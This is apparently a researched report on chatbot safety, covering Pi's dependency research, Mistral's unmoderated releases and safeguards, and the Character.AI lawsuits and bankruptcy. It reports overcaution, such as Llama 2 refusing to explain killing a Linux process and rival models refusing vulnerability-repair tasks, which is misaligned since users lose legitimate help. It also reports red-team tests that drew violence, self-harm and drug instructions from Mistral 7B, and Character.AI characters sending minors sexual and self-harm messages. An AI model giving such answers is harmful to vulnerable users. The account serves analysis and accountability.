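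The randomised results are less alarming for a chatbot like Pi. At a given level of use, people assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (0.03) but less dependent on the chatbot (−0.06), and both differences faded among heavier users. The engaging voice led to less dependence than text, so a warmer manner did not simply increase attachment. In exploratory results, which the researchers treat as tentative, people who saw the chatbot as a friend were more dependent on it and socialised less, and people who had used companion chatbots before were also more dependent.

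Participants in the trial averaged 5.32 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes, less than the average length Inflection gave for a single conversation with Pi. Nearly three-quarters of participants had never used a companion chatbot, and their average age was about 40. The trial gives some reason to worry about heavy use, but it can't show how half-hour conversations with Pi affected users, and four weeks may be too short for a dependency to form.

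Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could become more emotionally distant as a person uses it more, and could encourage that person to see other people. Hoffman described Pi as encouraging users to see other people, but didn't describe it as becoming more distant. Inflection intended Pi to know its users better over time, and at launch Pi could remember 100 turns of conversation.

### Microsoft and AI that seems conscious

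Later in March 2024, Suleyman and Simonyan left for Microsoft. Aona AI, a company that sells AI risk assessments, reports that Microsoft paid Inflection roughly $650 million and hired most of its staff. Gravestein writes in *Don't Sleep On Inflection AI* that Microsoft had in effect bought the company without formally acquiring it. Under White, Inflection turned to business customers, removed Pi from WhatsApp and Messenger, and capped how much people could use it. Inflection more likely introduced the caps to save money than to prevent dependency.

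The founders and most of the team left Pi even though the directors had a duty to the public. Suleyman, who had offered people a lasting relationship with a chatbot, left less than a year after Pi's launch. Anyone who had come to depend on Pi then had to get used to a reduced service. Safety training cannot remove this risk because it comes from the company's business decisions.

In August 2025, as head of Microsoft's AI business, Suleyman argued against building AI that seems conscious. He worried that people would come to believe that chatbots are conscious. A caption added later to a 2022 Fortune article connects his warning with Blake Lemoine, the engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient.

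Much of this position continues the limits set for Pi. In 2023 Suleyman had already called an AI "an 'it'" and a piece of software, and had ruled out romance and any pretence of being human. But those rules mostly governed what Pi said about itself. Inflection had also advertised Pi as curious, humble, eager to learn and quick to laugh, and Suleyman had said it had its own values. A chatbot with those traits can seem to have an inner life even if it reminds users that it is software, as the LaMDA paper had warned.

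Applied strictly, his 2025 argument would therefore have required changing Pi's personality as well as its rules. Pi could still have been kind, since a chatbot can ask a considerate question without implying that it has feelings, but it would have lost some of the charm that Inflection used to sell it. His caution was also more about how AI presents itself than how powerful it becomes. By late 2025 he had announced a team at Microsoft to build AI that could outperform people at every task, according to The Mishal Husain Show's *Mustafa Suleyman Isn’t Like Everyone Else in Silicon Valley*.

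## Mistral publishes a model without moderation, 2023 to 2026

Inflection ran Pi on its own servers, so it could change or restrict Pi at any time. Mistral, a French company, gave up that control over its first model by letting people download it. In late September 2023, it posted a link on Twitter to Mistral 7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* reports that within days a safety researcher showed that the model would readily answer requests that other companies' chatbots refused.

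### Why Mistral could not take the model back

Mistral distributed the model as a torrent, which splits a file into pieces that users send directly to each other. The link contains a fingerprint computed from the file instead of a server's address, so it keeps working as long as someone is sharing a complete copy. Neither Mistral nor a court could therefore delete the model by shutting down a website.

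An ordinary download would have been almost as hard to reverse, because nobody can recall the copies. Meta could withdraw its Galactica demonstration within three days, and Google could switch off Gemini's pictures of people, because both ran on company servers. Mistral had a newer version of the 7B model by December 2023, but anyone who preferred the first could keep using and sharing it. The licence, Apache 2.0, also let people alter the model for any purpose and sell the result.

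Mistral released the model in two forms. The base model had learned only to continue text. Given a question, it might answer or might add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. The other form, Mistral 7B Instruct, had extra training on example conversations, so it responded to requests as a chatbot does. Such training makes a model more helpful but does not necessarily teach it what to refuse.

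Mistral describes the first version as a base model that "therefore" has no moderation mechanisms. This is reasonable for a model that other developers will finish, but it is a weaker excuse for the Instruct version, which anyone could talk to straight away. Mistral had trained that version on publicly available conversations and called it a "quick demonstration" of how easily people could adapt the base model.

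### Röttger's test and Mistral's notice

Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled 178 questions with the model's answers. The answers in his list and in 404 Media's own tests included instructions for violence, self-harm and making illegal drugs, as well as arguments for discrimination. 404 Media gives examples but no failure rate, so the tests show that harmful answers were easy to get, but not how common they were.

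The model was also inconsistent. It refused one request about violence and suggested a therapist, but answered a closely related one. Some of the public conversations used to train it may have contained refusals, which would explain why it learned to refuse some requests without any deliberate safety work.

Advocates of open models argue that a language model only repeats what is already on the internet. 404 Media accepted this but pointed out that Google's search engine, given one of the same requests, listed a domestic violence hotline first. Mistral's model did not direct the person to help.

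Röttger objected most to Mistral's silence about safety. He wrote that the company "either did not run any safety evals, or decided not to release them". In his view, a well-funded company that meant to publish an unmoderated model should have said so from the start, especially when offering an alternative to Meta's Llama 2, which had safety as a key design principle.

After Röttger posted the answers on Twitter, Mistral added a notice to its release page saying that the Instruct model "does not have any moderation mechanism". The company said it looked forward to working with the community on guardrails. The notice was useful to developers who had not yet adopted the model, but Mistral could have published it with the release, since it already knew that it had not built any moderation.

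### The optional safety prompt

*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, October 2023) gave the first detailed account of the model and included a short section on guardrails. It proposed a four-sentence system prompt, which is text that a developer places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. The prompt begins "Always assist with care, respect, and truth."

With this prompt, the Instruct model declined all 175 unsafe questions in the team's test. The team also used MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks that another AI model marks out of 10, to measure how much the prompt reduced the model's usefulness.

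| Mistral 7B Instruct | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 6.84 |
| With Mistral's safety prompt | 6.58 |
| With Llama 2's safety prompt | 6.38 |

Mistral's prompt lowered the score by about 4% and Meta's by about 7%. Jiang and colleagues illustrated the difference with a question about how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. With their own companies' prompts, Mistral's model explained the command, while Llama 2 refused on the ground that terminating processes was unethical. Mistral had good reason to want fewer needless refusals like this one.

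Even if the 175 unsafe questions were a random sample of everything dangerous that people might ask, the model's perfect result would only show, with 95% confidence, that its true failure rate was below about 3 ÷ 175, or 1.7%. Jiang and colleagues do not say how they chose the questions or how many the model declined without the prompt. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, also had reason to doubt such prompts, because he had co-written the DeepMind paper in which Gopher insulted people despite instructions to be respectful.

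The prompt is optional. A developer building a chatbot for a bank will probably include it, but someone who downloads the model to get instructions for violence will leave it out. The prompt required no training, so Mistral could have released it with the model in September.

The team proposed a second safeguard, in which the model itself classifies a question or an answer as acceptable or as illegal, hateful or violent, or unqualified advice. It reported that the filter let through 95.6% of acceptable prompts (its recall) and that 99.4% of the prompts it let through were acceptable (its precision). At those rates, a developer who ran it on 1,000 acceptable and 1,000 unacceptable prompts would wrongly block 44 and wrongly let through about 6, a modest loss of acceptable prompts for catching nearly all the harmful ones. However, Mistral used its own test set, and the developer again has to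 choose to use the filter.

Mistral deliberately left safety training out of its next open model, Mixtral 8x7B. The documentation reproduced in *Mixtral 8X7B* (2023) describes the models as "not tuned for safety", so that users can "test and refine moderation based on their use cases", and refers people who want safer models to a tutorial.

### The argument for leaving safety to others

Mistral's leaders defended this policy by arguing that a language model is a general tool, that the people who build applications with it are responsible for making them safe, and that openness lets outsiders find the model's faults.

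Mensch made the first claim at a conference in October 2023. According to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), he called Mistral's models "middleware", software that other developers build on, and compared them to a programming language, which people can also use to make malware. The next month, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, he argued that governments ban malware but do not regulate the C programming language, even though people can write malware in it.

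The comparison with C leaves out how much a language model contributes. A person has to know how to write malware in C, whereas Mistral 7B gave harmful instructions in plain English to people who simply asked. In *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue*, the Mozilla Foundation also did not treat a model's generality as a reason for an exemption, and wanted the law to cover AI systems without one specific purpose. In the statement that Willison (2023) reproduced, Mensch conceded that models work at "a higher level of abstraction" than C but insisted that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework".

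That concession weakens Mensch's case, because a user needs less skill at a higher level of abstraction. His description of the technology has also changed. In September 2026 he said that AI agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*), whereas a programming language does nothing until someone writes a program in it. He still proposed putting controls around the model, with systems that contain and monitor agents.

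The claim about responsibility is stronger for some uses than for others. A bank knows who its customers are and what its chatbot is for, so it can judge better than Mistral which answers would do harm. But the Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* objects that a model's developer makes choices that nobody can fully correct later. For instance, biases in the training data will make the model's answers more discriminatory whatever application makers do. And when someone runs the model at home, there is no application maker to take responsibility.

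Mensch answered on a podcast that regulators should put pressure on the makers of applications, who would then demand safer and more controllable models. According to TubeGraph's summary of the conversation, he called this "second order pressure". The mechanism is plausible for business customers, who could lose money or face lawsuits over a bad answer. It does nothing about people who want harmful answers, since they don't press Mistral for safer models.

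The third claim has the best evidence. Mistral wrote at the launch that open models would be "precious safeguards" because public institutions and companies could inspect them for flaws. Röttger did almost exactly this without needing anyone's permission. Google had reportedly refused to let outside researchers inspect LaMDA.

The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records that Mistral released the model in December 2025 and published its weights, but no information about the data used for training or fine-tuning. Outsiders can use the weights to find a racist answer, but may be unable to trace it to the text that caused it. Scrutiny after publication also comes too late to protect people from copies already in circulation. For this reason, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) recommended staged release and structured access until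 regulators better understood how the models affected people. The institute wanted developers to prove that their models were safe before distributing them widely.

Mistral's leaders have mostly replied to this kind of argument by questioning their rivals' motives. In June 2026 Mensch accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "fear marketing" and said they wanted regulation to entrench monopolies, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). Three months later he called the American debate about safety "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", and Constantin reports that Mistral had no plans to slow down. He may be right that large companies gain from strict rules, but that would not make it easier to fix a fault in a model that people have already downloaded.

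Mistral has not always followed its own argument for openness. It kept the weights of its first flagship, *Mistral Large*, closed and sold access through its servers. For some other commercial models, customers receive the weights but must treat them as "highly confidential" under Mistral's *Partner-served deployment terms*. If public scrutiny were the main reason to publish weights, the case for publishing would have been strongest for the company's most capable model. Keeping a model closed to protect income is normal, but it doesn't show caution about releasing chatbots.

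### Filters, tests and the European code, 2024 to 2026

On 7 November 2024 Mistral introduced a moderation service for developers, which uses a language model to sort text into nine categories of undesirable content, including personal information and unqualified advice. The model can classify a single text or the last message of a conversation, taking the earlier messages into account. It was trained on 11 languages in particular. Mistral (2024) wrote that "system level guardrails are critical" to protecting products built with its models.

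The same moderation service already ran in Le Chat, Mistral's own chatbot. Mistral therefore took on the duty it assigned to other application makers. Developers who downloaded its models could now send text to the service too, but were not required to.

A filter of this kind can help a lot. MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*, a benchmark result for French, gives a Mistral model with a filter on its answers an overall grade of "Very Good", the second highest of five. The grade does not apply to the model alone.

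Models that read images raised a new problem, because a harmful request can be in a picture instead of the user's text. Enkrypt AI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, reported in May 2025 that two of Mistral's image-reading models, Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12B, gave dangerous answers far more often than comparable OpenAI and Anthropic models. The subjects included the sexual exploitation of children and chemical and nuclear weapons. Enkrypt AI sells protection against such failures, so it had an interest in publicising them. Its results are still troubling, because Mistral's *Child abuse prevention* commits the company to stress-testing models throughout development, deploying them in phases, and adding a child safety section to the document that accompanies each model.

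The EU's final AI Act also went against Mensch's advice by placing duties on the developers of general-purpose models as well as on the businesses that use them. In 2025 Mistral agreed to sign a voluntary code of practice on how developers can comply, although Meta refused. The code's Safety and Security Chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which artificialintelligenceact.eu describes as the most advanced on the EU market. Mistral lists Large 3 simply as a "General Purpose AI Model". If Mistral considers Large 3 outside the systemic-risk group, the chapter's requirements do not apply to it, and Mistral's signature is little evidence of how it tested that model.

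Mistral's later filters addressed some earlier weaknesses. The moderation model it released in March 2026 detects jailbreaks and can process conversations of up to about 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the company offers it free (Mistral, 2026). That August, Mistral published Shieldstral, a small safety classifier for text and images that it says outperforms models up to seven times its size. Shieldstral has open weights, so someone who runs a Mistral model on their own computers can choose to run the filter there too.

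### Large 4 and three weeks of testing

Mistral released its largest model, Mistral Large 4, more cautiously than Mistral 7B. The new model has a trillion parameters, more than 100 times as many as Mistral 7B. On 6 October 2026 Mistral opened a public preview on its own servers and promised to publish the weights later that month, after about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity companies and government authorities. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, describes the staged rollout as central to how Mistral presented the model.

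During the preview, cybersecurity firms, vetted partners and public authorities attacked the model in realistic conditions. Mistral gave them a version with lighter moderation and more extensive hacking abilities than the public version. Anthropic had similarly offered Mythos to approved organisations and Fable to everyone else. Anthropic kept the weights of both private, whereas Mistral planned from the start to publish Large 4's weights within the month.

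Mistral released the weights in late October, after further training. It reports that the built-in guardrails refused an average of 96.6% of malicious hacking requests across prompts from three public test sets, compared with 95% for the preview version. Among the other open models it tested, Kimi K3 refused 94%, GLM-5.3 87%, Gemma-4-31B 84% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%.

These safeguards are far better than Mistral 7B's, and they are part of the model, so users do not have to switch them on. But further training can remove the refusals, so the score applies only to the model as Mistral published it. With a score of 96.6%, even that model would answer about 34 in every 1,000 such requests.

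Mistral wanted Large 4 to refuse less often than rival models in some cases. In a test that requires a model to reproduce a real software vulnerability and then repair it, Large 4's preview version scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task. Security staff often need to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, but attackers need the same skill. Whether Large 4's guardrails can distinguish defenders from attackers depends partly on the purpose users state, which may be false.

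Mistral argues that defenders should not depend on a supplier that can refuse their requests or cut off access during an attack. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for part of June 2026 gives this argument some force. A hospital with its own copy of Large 4 would not lose it if a government or company changed its mind, but neither would criminals who had a copy.

Three weeks was a short time to look for faults in such a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, writes that Mistral described its early testers only as governments and enterprises, and that these testers wanted more control over how long the model thinks. Mistral also published praise from the consulting firm Booz Allen, whose tests measured how well the model finds flaws in software. Those tests are useful to customers but give little evidence of how well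 the model resists misuse.

LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that independent tests supported Mistral's claims about Large 4's cybersecurity skills, but that outsiders learned little about the model's strengths and flaws from the published weights. The security company Orange Cyberdefense still planned to test the model in depth at the end of October. If those tests reveal a serious danger, Mistral can fix the copy on its own servers but not the copies others have downloaded.

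### DeepMind's influence and Meta's

Mensch came to Mistral from DeepMind, which kept its language models private, and his co-founders Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta. Both laboratories influenced the design of Mistral 7B. Jiang and colleagues summarise the model's structure by listing the changes from Meta's LLaMA, and at least four of the 18 people who wrote their paper had worked on LLaMA. Their paper also builds on a study that Mensch and another Mistral researcher, Diego de las Casas, had co-written at DeepMind on how to make the best use of a given amount of computing power.

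Mistral's release policy has much more in common with Meta's. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody leaked them as a torrent. That July Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for general use. In September Mistral deliberately released its own model's weights as a torrent. Lample and Lacroix had seen how quickly outside developers adopted LLaMA and built on it.

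But Meta had trained the chat version of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, and Mistral released its Instruct model without comparable training. Meta's example helps explain why Mistral released open weights, but not why it left out safeguards. DeepMind's example explains neither choice, although Mensch's argument that safety belongs in the application resembles one in the Gopher paper. Many software developers take the same view of their tools, so he may not have learned it at DeepMind.

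Mistral's business may explain its release decisions as much as its founders' careers do. When it was a few months old, Mistral could not match OpenAI's computing power, but it could attract developers with a free model that they could alter. It withheld the weights when it had a flagship model to sell. By 2026 it was selling Large 4 to businesses and governments that wanted to run AI on their own infrastructure, and these customers had reason to want both the weights and some guardrails. The founders' time at Meta probably made open release seem normal to them, but Mistral published Mistral 7B without safety training, which neither Meta nor DeepMind had done with its own chatbots.

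## Harm to minors and the end of Character.AI, 2024 to 2026

Mistral's first model gave harmful answers to people who asked for them. In the lawsuits against Character.AI, families say its characters drew their children into conversations about sex, self-harm and violence. Most of these conversations took place before August 2024, when Google paid for the company's technology and rehired its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas.

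### The death of Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, including one based on *Game of Thrones*. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* calls it the first wrongful death lawsuit against an AI chatbot company. Tech Justice Law represents Sewell's parents, so its account is their side of the case.

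The chat logs are the strongest evidence. They contain romantic and sexual messages from characters to Sewell. One character urged him to stay "loyal" to it by not engaging with "other women". He told a character he was having suicidal thoughts. His parents' lawyers say the app did not respond with any meaningful safeguard and that the character kept bringing the subject up. In the last exchange before his death, a character told him to "come home" to it.

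Garcia also alleges that Sewell's mental health declined soon after he downloaded the app, that he used it compulsively, and that he lost sleep, had problems at school and withdrew from other people. She argues that the company recklessly designed its characters to seem human and marketed them to children, and that her son's death was a predictable result.

The logs show what the characters wrote to Sewell, although his mother's lawyers chose which passages to publish. Nobody can tell from them what he would have done without the app. He might have turned to a chatbot because he was already unhappy, and the chatbot might then have made him worse. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and no court ruled on the causes of his.

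### The two children in Texas

In December 2024 two Texas families sued the same defendants over alleged harm to a 17-year-old boy, J.F., and an 11-year-old, B.R. Both children survived. Tech Justice Law's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. v. Character Technologies* summarises their claims that several characters encouraged J.F. to harm himself and that both children saw highly sexualised content. J.F.'s family also alleges that characters turned him against his parents and his church, talked him out of seeking help, and practised psychotherapy on him without a licence.

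In the best-known allegation, the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* says a character told J.F. that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to their limiting his time online. The message, which the families reproduced in a screenshot, is less direct. The character wrote that it was sometimes not surprised by news of children who kill their parents after years of abuse, and that it could understand a little why this happens. It did not tell J.F. to do anything, but this was still an appalling thing to write to an angry teenager, and it compared a limit on screen time to abuse.

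### The legal theories

The families relied mainly on product liability, the law that makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a dangerous product. To prove a design defect, they had to show that the app was unreasonably dangerous as designed. The Texas families argued that a safer design was feasible at little or no extra cost. Google's work on LaMDA partly supports this, since fine-tuning the model took a tiny share of the computing power used for training, though paying people to label answers was expensive.

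The families also claimed that the company had failed to warn parents and users of dangers it knew about. They accused it of negligence, both for careless design and for breaking laws against the sexual solicitation of minors. In Texas they added a claim under the federal children's privacy law, which requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13.

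Internet companies in the United States can usually avoid liability for what their users post, so the Texas families argued that Character.AI itself produced the characters' replies. The facts strongly support this argument, because even if a user wrote a character's name, description and greeting, the company's language model wrote everything the character said afterwards.

The families accused Google of aiding and abetting. They alleged that it knew Shazeer and De Freitas intended to launch a defective product and still gave them substantial help by contributing to the underlying technology and providing financial support. Google had earlier refused to release Meena out of caution, and the families cited that refusal as proof that De Freitas knew the technology was dangerous. The refusal also suggested that Google knew, which supported the claim against it.

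That inference is only partly fair. Google's managers knew that chatbots could harm people, because the company had published papers about it. But they could know the general risks of chatbots in 2020 without knowing, in 2022, how another company had built its product and who would be allowed to use it. The Texas families were also wrong to suggest that Google withheld Meena simply because it was too dangerous, since its managers worried about embarrassment as well.

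### The ruling of May 2025

On 24 January 2025, Character.AI asked the Florida court to dismiss Garcia's case. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, the company argued that her claims would impose liability for expressive content and violate millions of users' right to receive protected speech. On similar grounds, courts have often rejected attempts to blame films, games or music for a suicide. Google answered that it had no role in Sewell's death.

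District Judge Anne Conway ruled on 21 May 2025 that most of Garcia's claims could proceed. At this stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then allow her to win.

| Issue | Ruling | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the characters' replies are speech | Conway was "not prepared" to say so "at this stage" | The company could argue it again with more evidence |
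| Whether the company can rely on its users' right to receive speech | It can | Whether that right would defeat Garcia's claims |
| Whether the app can count as a product | It can, where the claim concerns a defect in the app and not an idea expressed in a chat | Whether the app was defective |
| Whether Google can be liable | The claims about its role could proceed | What Google knew and whether it helped |
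| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | – |

Conway found the defendants' argument that chatbot replies are speech inadequate, but she did not rule that every such argument would fail. Legal Newsline quotes her as saying that the defendants "fail to articulate" why words strung together by a language model are speech. Her words support the narrower account of the decision in the Associated Press report that the Free Speech Center republished. Tech Justice Law describes a broader ruling, writing that she concluded that chatbot replies lack the human intent needed to count as speech.

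FIRE, a free-speech organisation, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. It also points out that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately if a judge refuses to dismiss a case. An AI company might therefore have to go through an expensive trial before a higher court decides whether its chatbot's replies are protected. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman expected the decision to encourage similar suits but thought it might give plaintiffs false hope.

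The criticism has some force, because people use chatbots to write stories and discuss politics, and a broad rule that none of this is speech would let governments censor it. But Conway did not need such a rule to let Garcia's lawsuit continue, because claims that the app lacked age checks, or that nothing happened when a child mentioned suicide, are about how the company built its service.

### What Character.AI changed, and when

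Character.AI made most of its safety changes for minors after Sewell's death, and several of them within weeks of a lawsuit.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Announced a pop-up directing users who mention self-harm to a crisis line, a notice after an hour of use, and changes to its models for minors |
| December 2024 | Introduced a separate, more restricted model for users under 18 |
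| March 2025 | Offered parents a weekly report of a teenager's time on the app and most-used characters |
| October to November 2025 | Limited open-ended chats for under-18s, then ended them |
| 2026 | Announced more help for users who express thoughts of self-harm, closer monitoring of conversations, and a way to block other users |

Character.AI introduced each of these measures at least two years after launch, so they were repairs rather than precautions. The company could have included a crisis pop-up when it launched in September 2022. The LaMDA team had already listed self-harm among the subjects its chatbot must not assist with, and by May 2023 Inflection had designed Pi to recommend professional help.

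Character.AI's notice after an hour was a new kind of safeguard for the company, triggered by how long a user had been talking, regardless of what the characters had written. But users could dismiss it and continue, and a teenager enjoying a conversation has little reason to stop.

Ending open-ended chats for minors went much further. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the company called its measures "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than its competitors' policies. The comparison is probably accurate, since general chatbots such as ChatGPT remained open to teenagers. Ending the chats was also a sacrifice for a company whose users had been mostly young. Garcia nonetheless said it came too late.

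There is little evidence on how well any of this worked. The Texas families ran tests before they sued, and said the characters consistently broke the company's own terms of service. Those tests predate the separate model for teenagers, so they can't show whether it helped. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes an entry in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI dangers, which describes "grooming, sexualized roleplay, and predatory behavior" towards users posing as minors. That is reason to doubt the filters, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

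Nobody appears to have published a test of the 2025 ban, which depended on the company knowing which users were under 18. The ban ended a type of chat but did not close accounts, so the roughly 2.1 million American accounts that still belonged to registered minors in November 2026 don't show that it failed. That figure also excludes the children most likely to evade the ban, who had given a false age.

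### Settlements and state lawsuits

In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia, the Texas families and families in other states. They did not publish the terms. The settlements meant no jury would hear Garcia's evidence and no higher court would review Conway's ruling in her case. The settlements are poor evidence of guilt, since a company may pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial it expects to win. But Google's decision to settle does suggest it saw some risk in letting a jury consider its relationship with Character.AI.

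State governments were harder to satisfy. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general urged AI companies to see children "through the eyes of a parent, not the eyes of a predator" and to "err on the side of child safety, always", in a letter published by their national association (NAAG, 2025). A company that followed the second instruction literally would have kept companion chatbots away from children until it had good evidence that the chatbots were safe, which is a stricter rule than Google applies today.

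The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint*, filed in January 2026, names Character.AI and its founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, as defendants, but not Google. The state treated the launch as a decision the two founders had made and could be held personally responsible for, even though both had left the company by then.

### Why the company went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a business keep running while a court supervises the sale of its assets. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

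Adams set out Character.AI's finances in a sworn declaration, which Rijo (2026) analyses in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives more figures that 404 Media took from the declaration.

| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | About $7 million on average |
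| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | About $2.5 million on average |
| Revenue, August 2026 | $5.3 million |
| Operating loss, August 2026 | $8 million to $9 million |

August 2026 was the company's best month for revenue, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and about $2.5 million from advertising, but its average monthly computing bill alone was higher than that. Computing and staff together cost about $9.5 million a month, so the company would have lost roughly $4 million that month before legal fees and any other expenses. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports the company's own view that its enormous legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

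The lawsuits probably did more damage by frightening investors than through legal fees. Many AI companies lose money for years and survive on loans and investment. Rijo writes that lawsuits and regulators scared investors away from Character.AI. Many of its employees also left because they doubted it would last.

Character.AI had its highest monthly revenue nine months after it stopped minors from chatting freely. Revenue might have been higher still with teenagers, but the ban clearly did not cause it to collapse, so the figures do not support the conclusion that safety ruined the company. Character.AI also cut its computing costs by moving to cheaper chips and adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own. This meant giving up one of its original purposes, because Shazeer had started the company partly to pay for ever larger models.

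The company introduced advertising in mid-2025, which gave it a stronger reason to keep people talking. Adams told the court that the service had 12 million monthly users, well below the 20 million the states cited, and that active users still spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. An investor had cited the same average in 2023 as a reason to invest. Adams did not say whether he had measured it before or after the limits on minors. If the average is right, two years of safety changes had done little to reduce how long people used the app.

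### The sale of the app and its chats

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a group of attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the notice reserved their rights and was not yet an objection.

They objected in November, when they saw the terms. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) had set out Character.AI's plan to sell or license its assets. On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before, as the first bidder for the platform. Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs offered to pay $10 million in cash and take on some liabilities. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial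 backer secret.

The assets included private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, among them the 2.1 million registered to minors. They also included IP addresses, location data and the risk scores the company had assigned to flagged users. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia argued that state law barred the sale of such information and that the proposed agreement did not limit how the buyer could use it or pass it on. They asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations.

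Their concern was more serious than it would be for most apps because of what users had told the characters. When two consumer groups tested the service, a character posing as a therapist promised that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me". But the company had kept users' chats and used them to train its models. Garcia (2025) had objected in Senate testimony that a chatbot's memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

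Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.AI's app and ongoing business in early December. Its bid was worth over $32 million. Cash made up $24.7 million of this, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026), and the rest was other consideration. Disney, which had earlier ordered Character.AI to stop using its characters, agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. In 2023 investors had valued the whole company at $1 billion.

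The final terms exclude minors' data. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that no accounts of users under 18, "or their associated data", will go to the buyer. It says adults' information will move with the platform so they can keep their characters and chat histories, and denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

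This is a substantial concession to the states, but it falls short of what they asked for. They wanted to protect any chat that a user had written as a minor. A 16-year-old who confided in a character in 2024 is now 18, so their account no longer counts as a minor's. The promise also doesn't obviously protect children who registered with a false age, and leaving out the accounts doesn't remove what the models learned from them. For this last reason, Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether it had the right to use the data.

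### Whether Google's caution would have prevented the harm

If Shazeer and De Freitas had kept their chatbot from the public, as Google did, these cases would not have happened. Sewell could not have talked to Character.AI's characters, though he might have found another companion chatbot, since Replika already existed.

However, Google's refusal to release its chatbot applied only to Google. Its two most determined chatbot builders left because of the refusal and had a similar system open to the public within a year. Withholding a model doesn't stop engineers from taking what they know elsewhere. Google might have protected more people if it had also offered a route to release that its own staff found acceptable, such as a trial limited to adults.

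Character.AI could have copied Google's safety method and still launched. For LaMDA, raters judged whether each answer broke a written rule, and a filter then removed answers the raters would probably have called unsafe. Nobody has applied that test to the chats in these lawsuits, so the assessments below are estimates based on Google's published rules.

| What the families describe | Google's rule for LaMDA | Would the test have caught it? |
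|---|---|---|
| Encouragement to self-harm | Prohibited | Very probably |
| Sexual messages | Prohibited | Very probably, if explicit |
| Sympathy for children who kill their parents | Prohibited remarks that condone violence | Probably |
| A character acting as a therapist | Prohibited medical advice, but not a false claim to be a professional | Sometimes |
| A request that a boy stay "loyal" | None | Probably not |
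| "Come home" | None | Only if the rater could see that he had mentioned suicide |
| Months of heavy use, lost sleep and isolation | None | No |

Google's method would therefore have removed many of the worst messages. If Character.AI had applied all of Google's rules to every character, J.F. would probably have seen far less about violence and self-harm. The company's two founders knew the method thoroughly, so its failure to stop such messages is hard to excuse.

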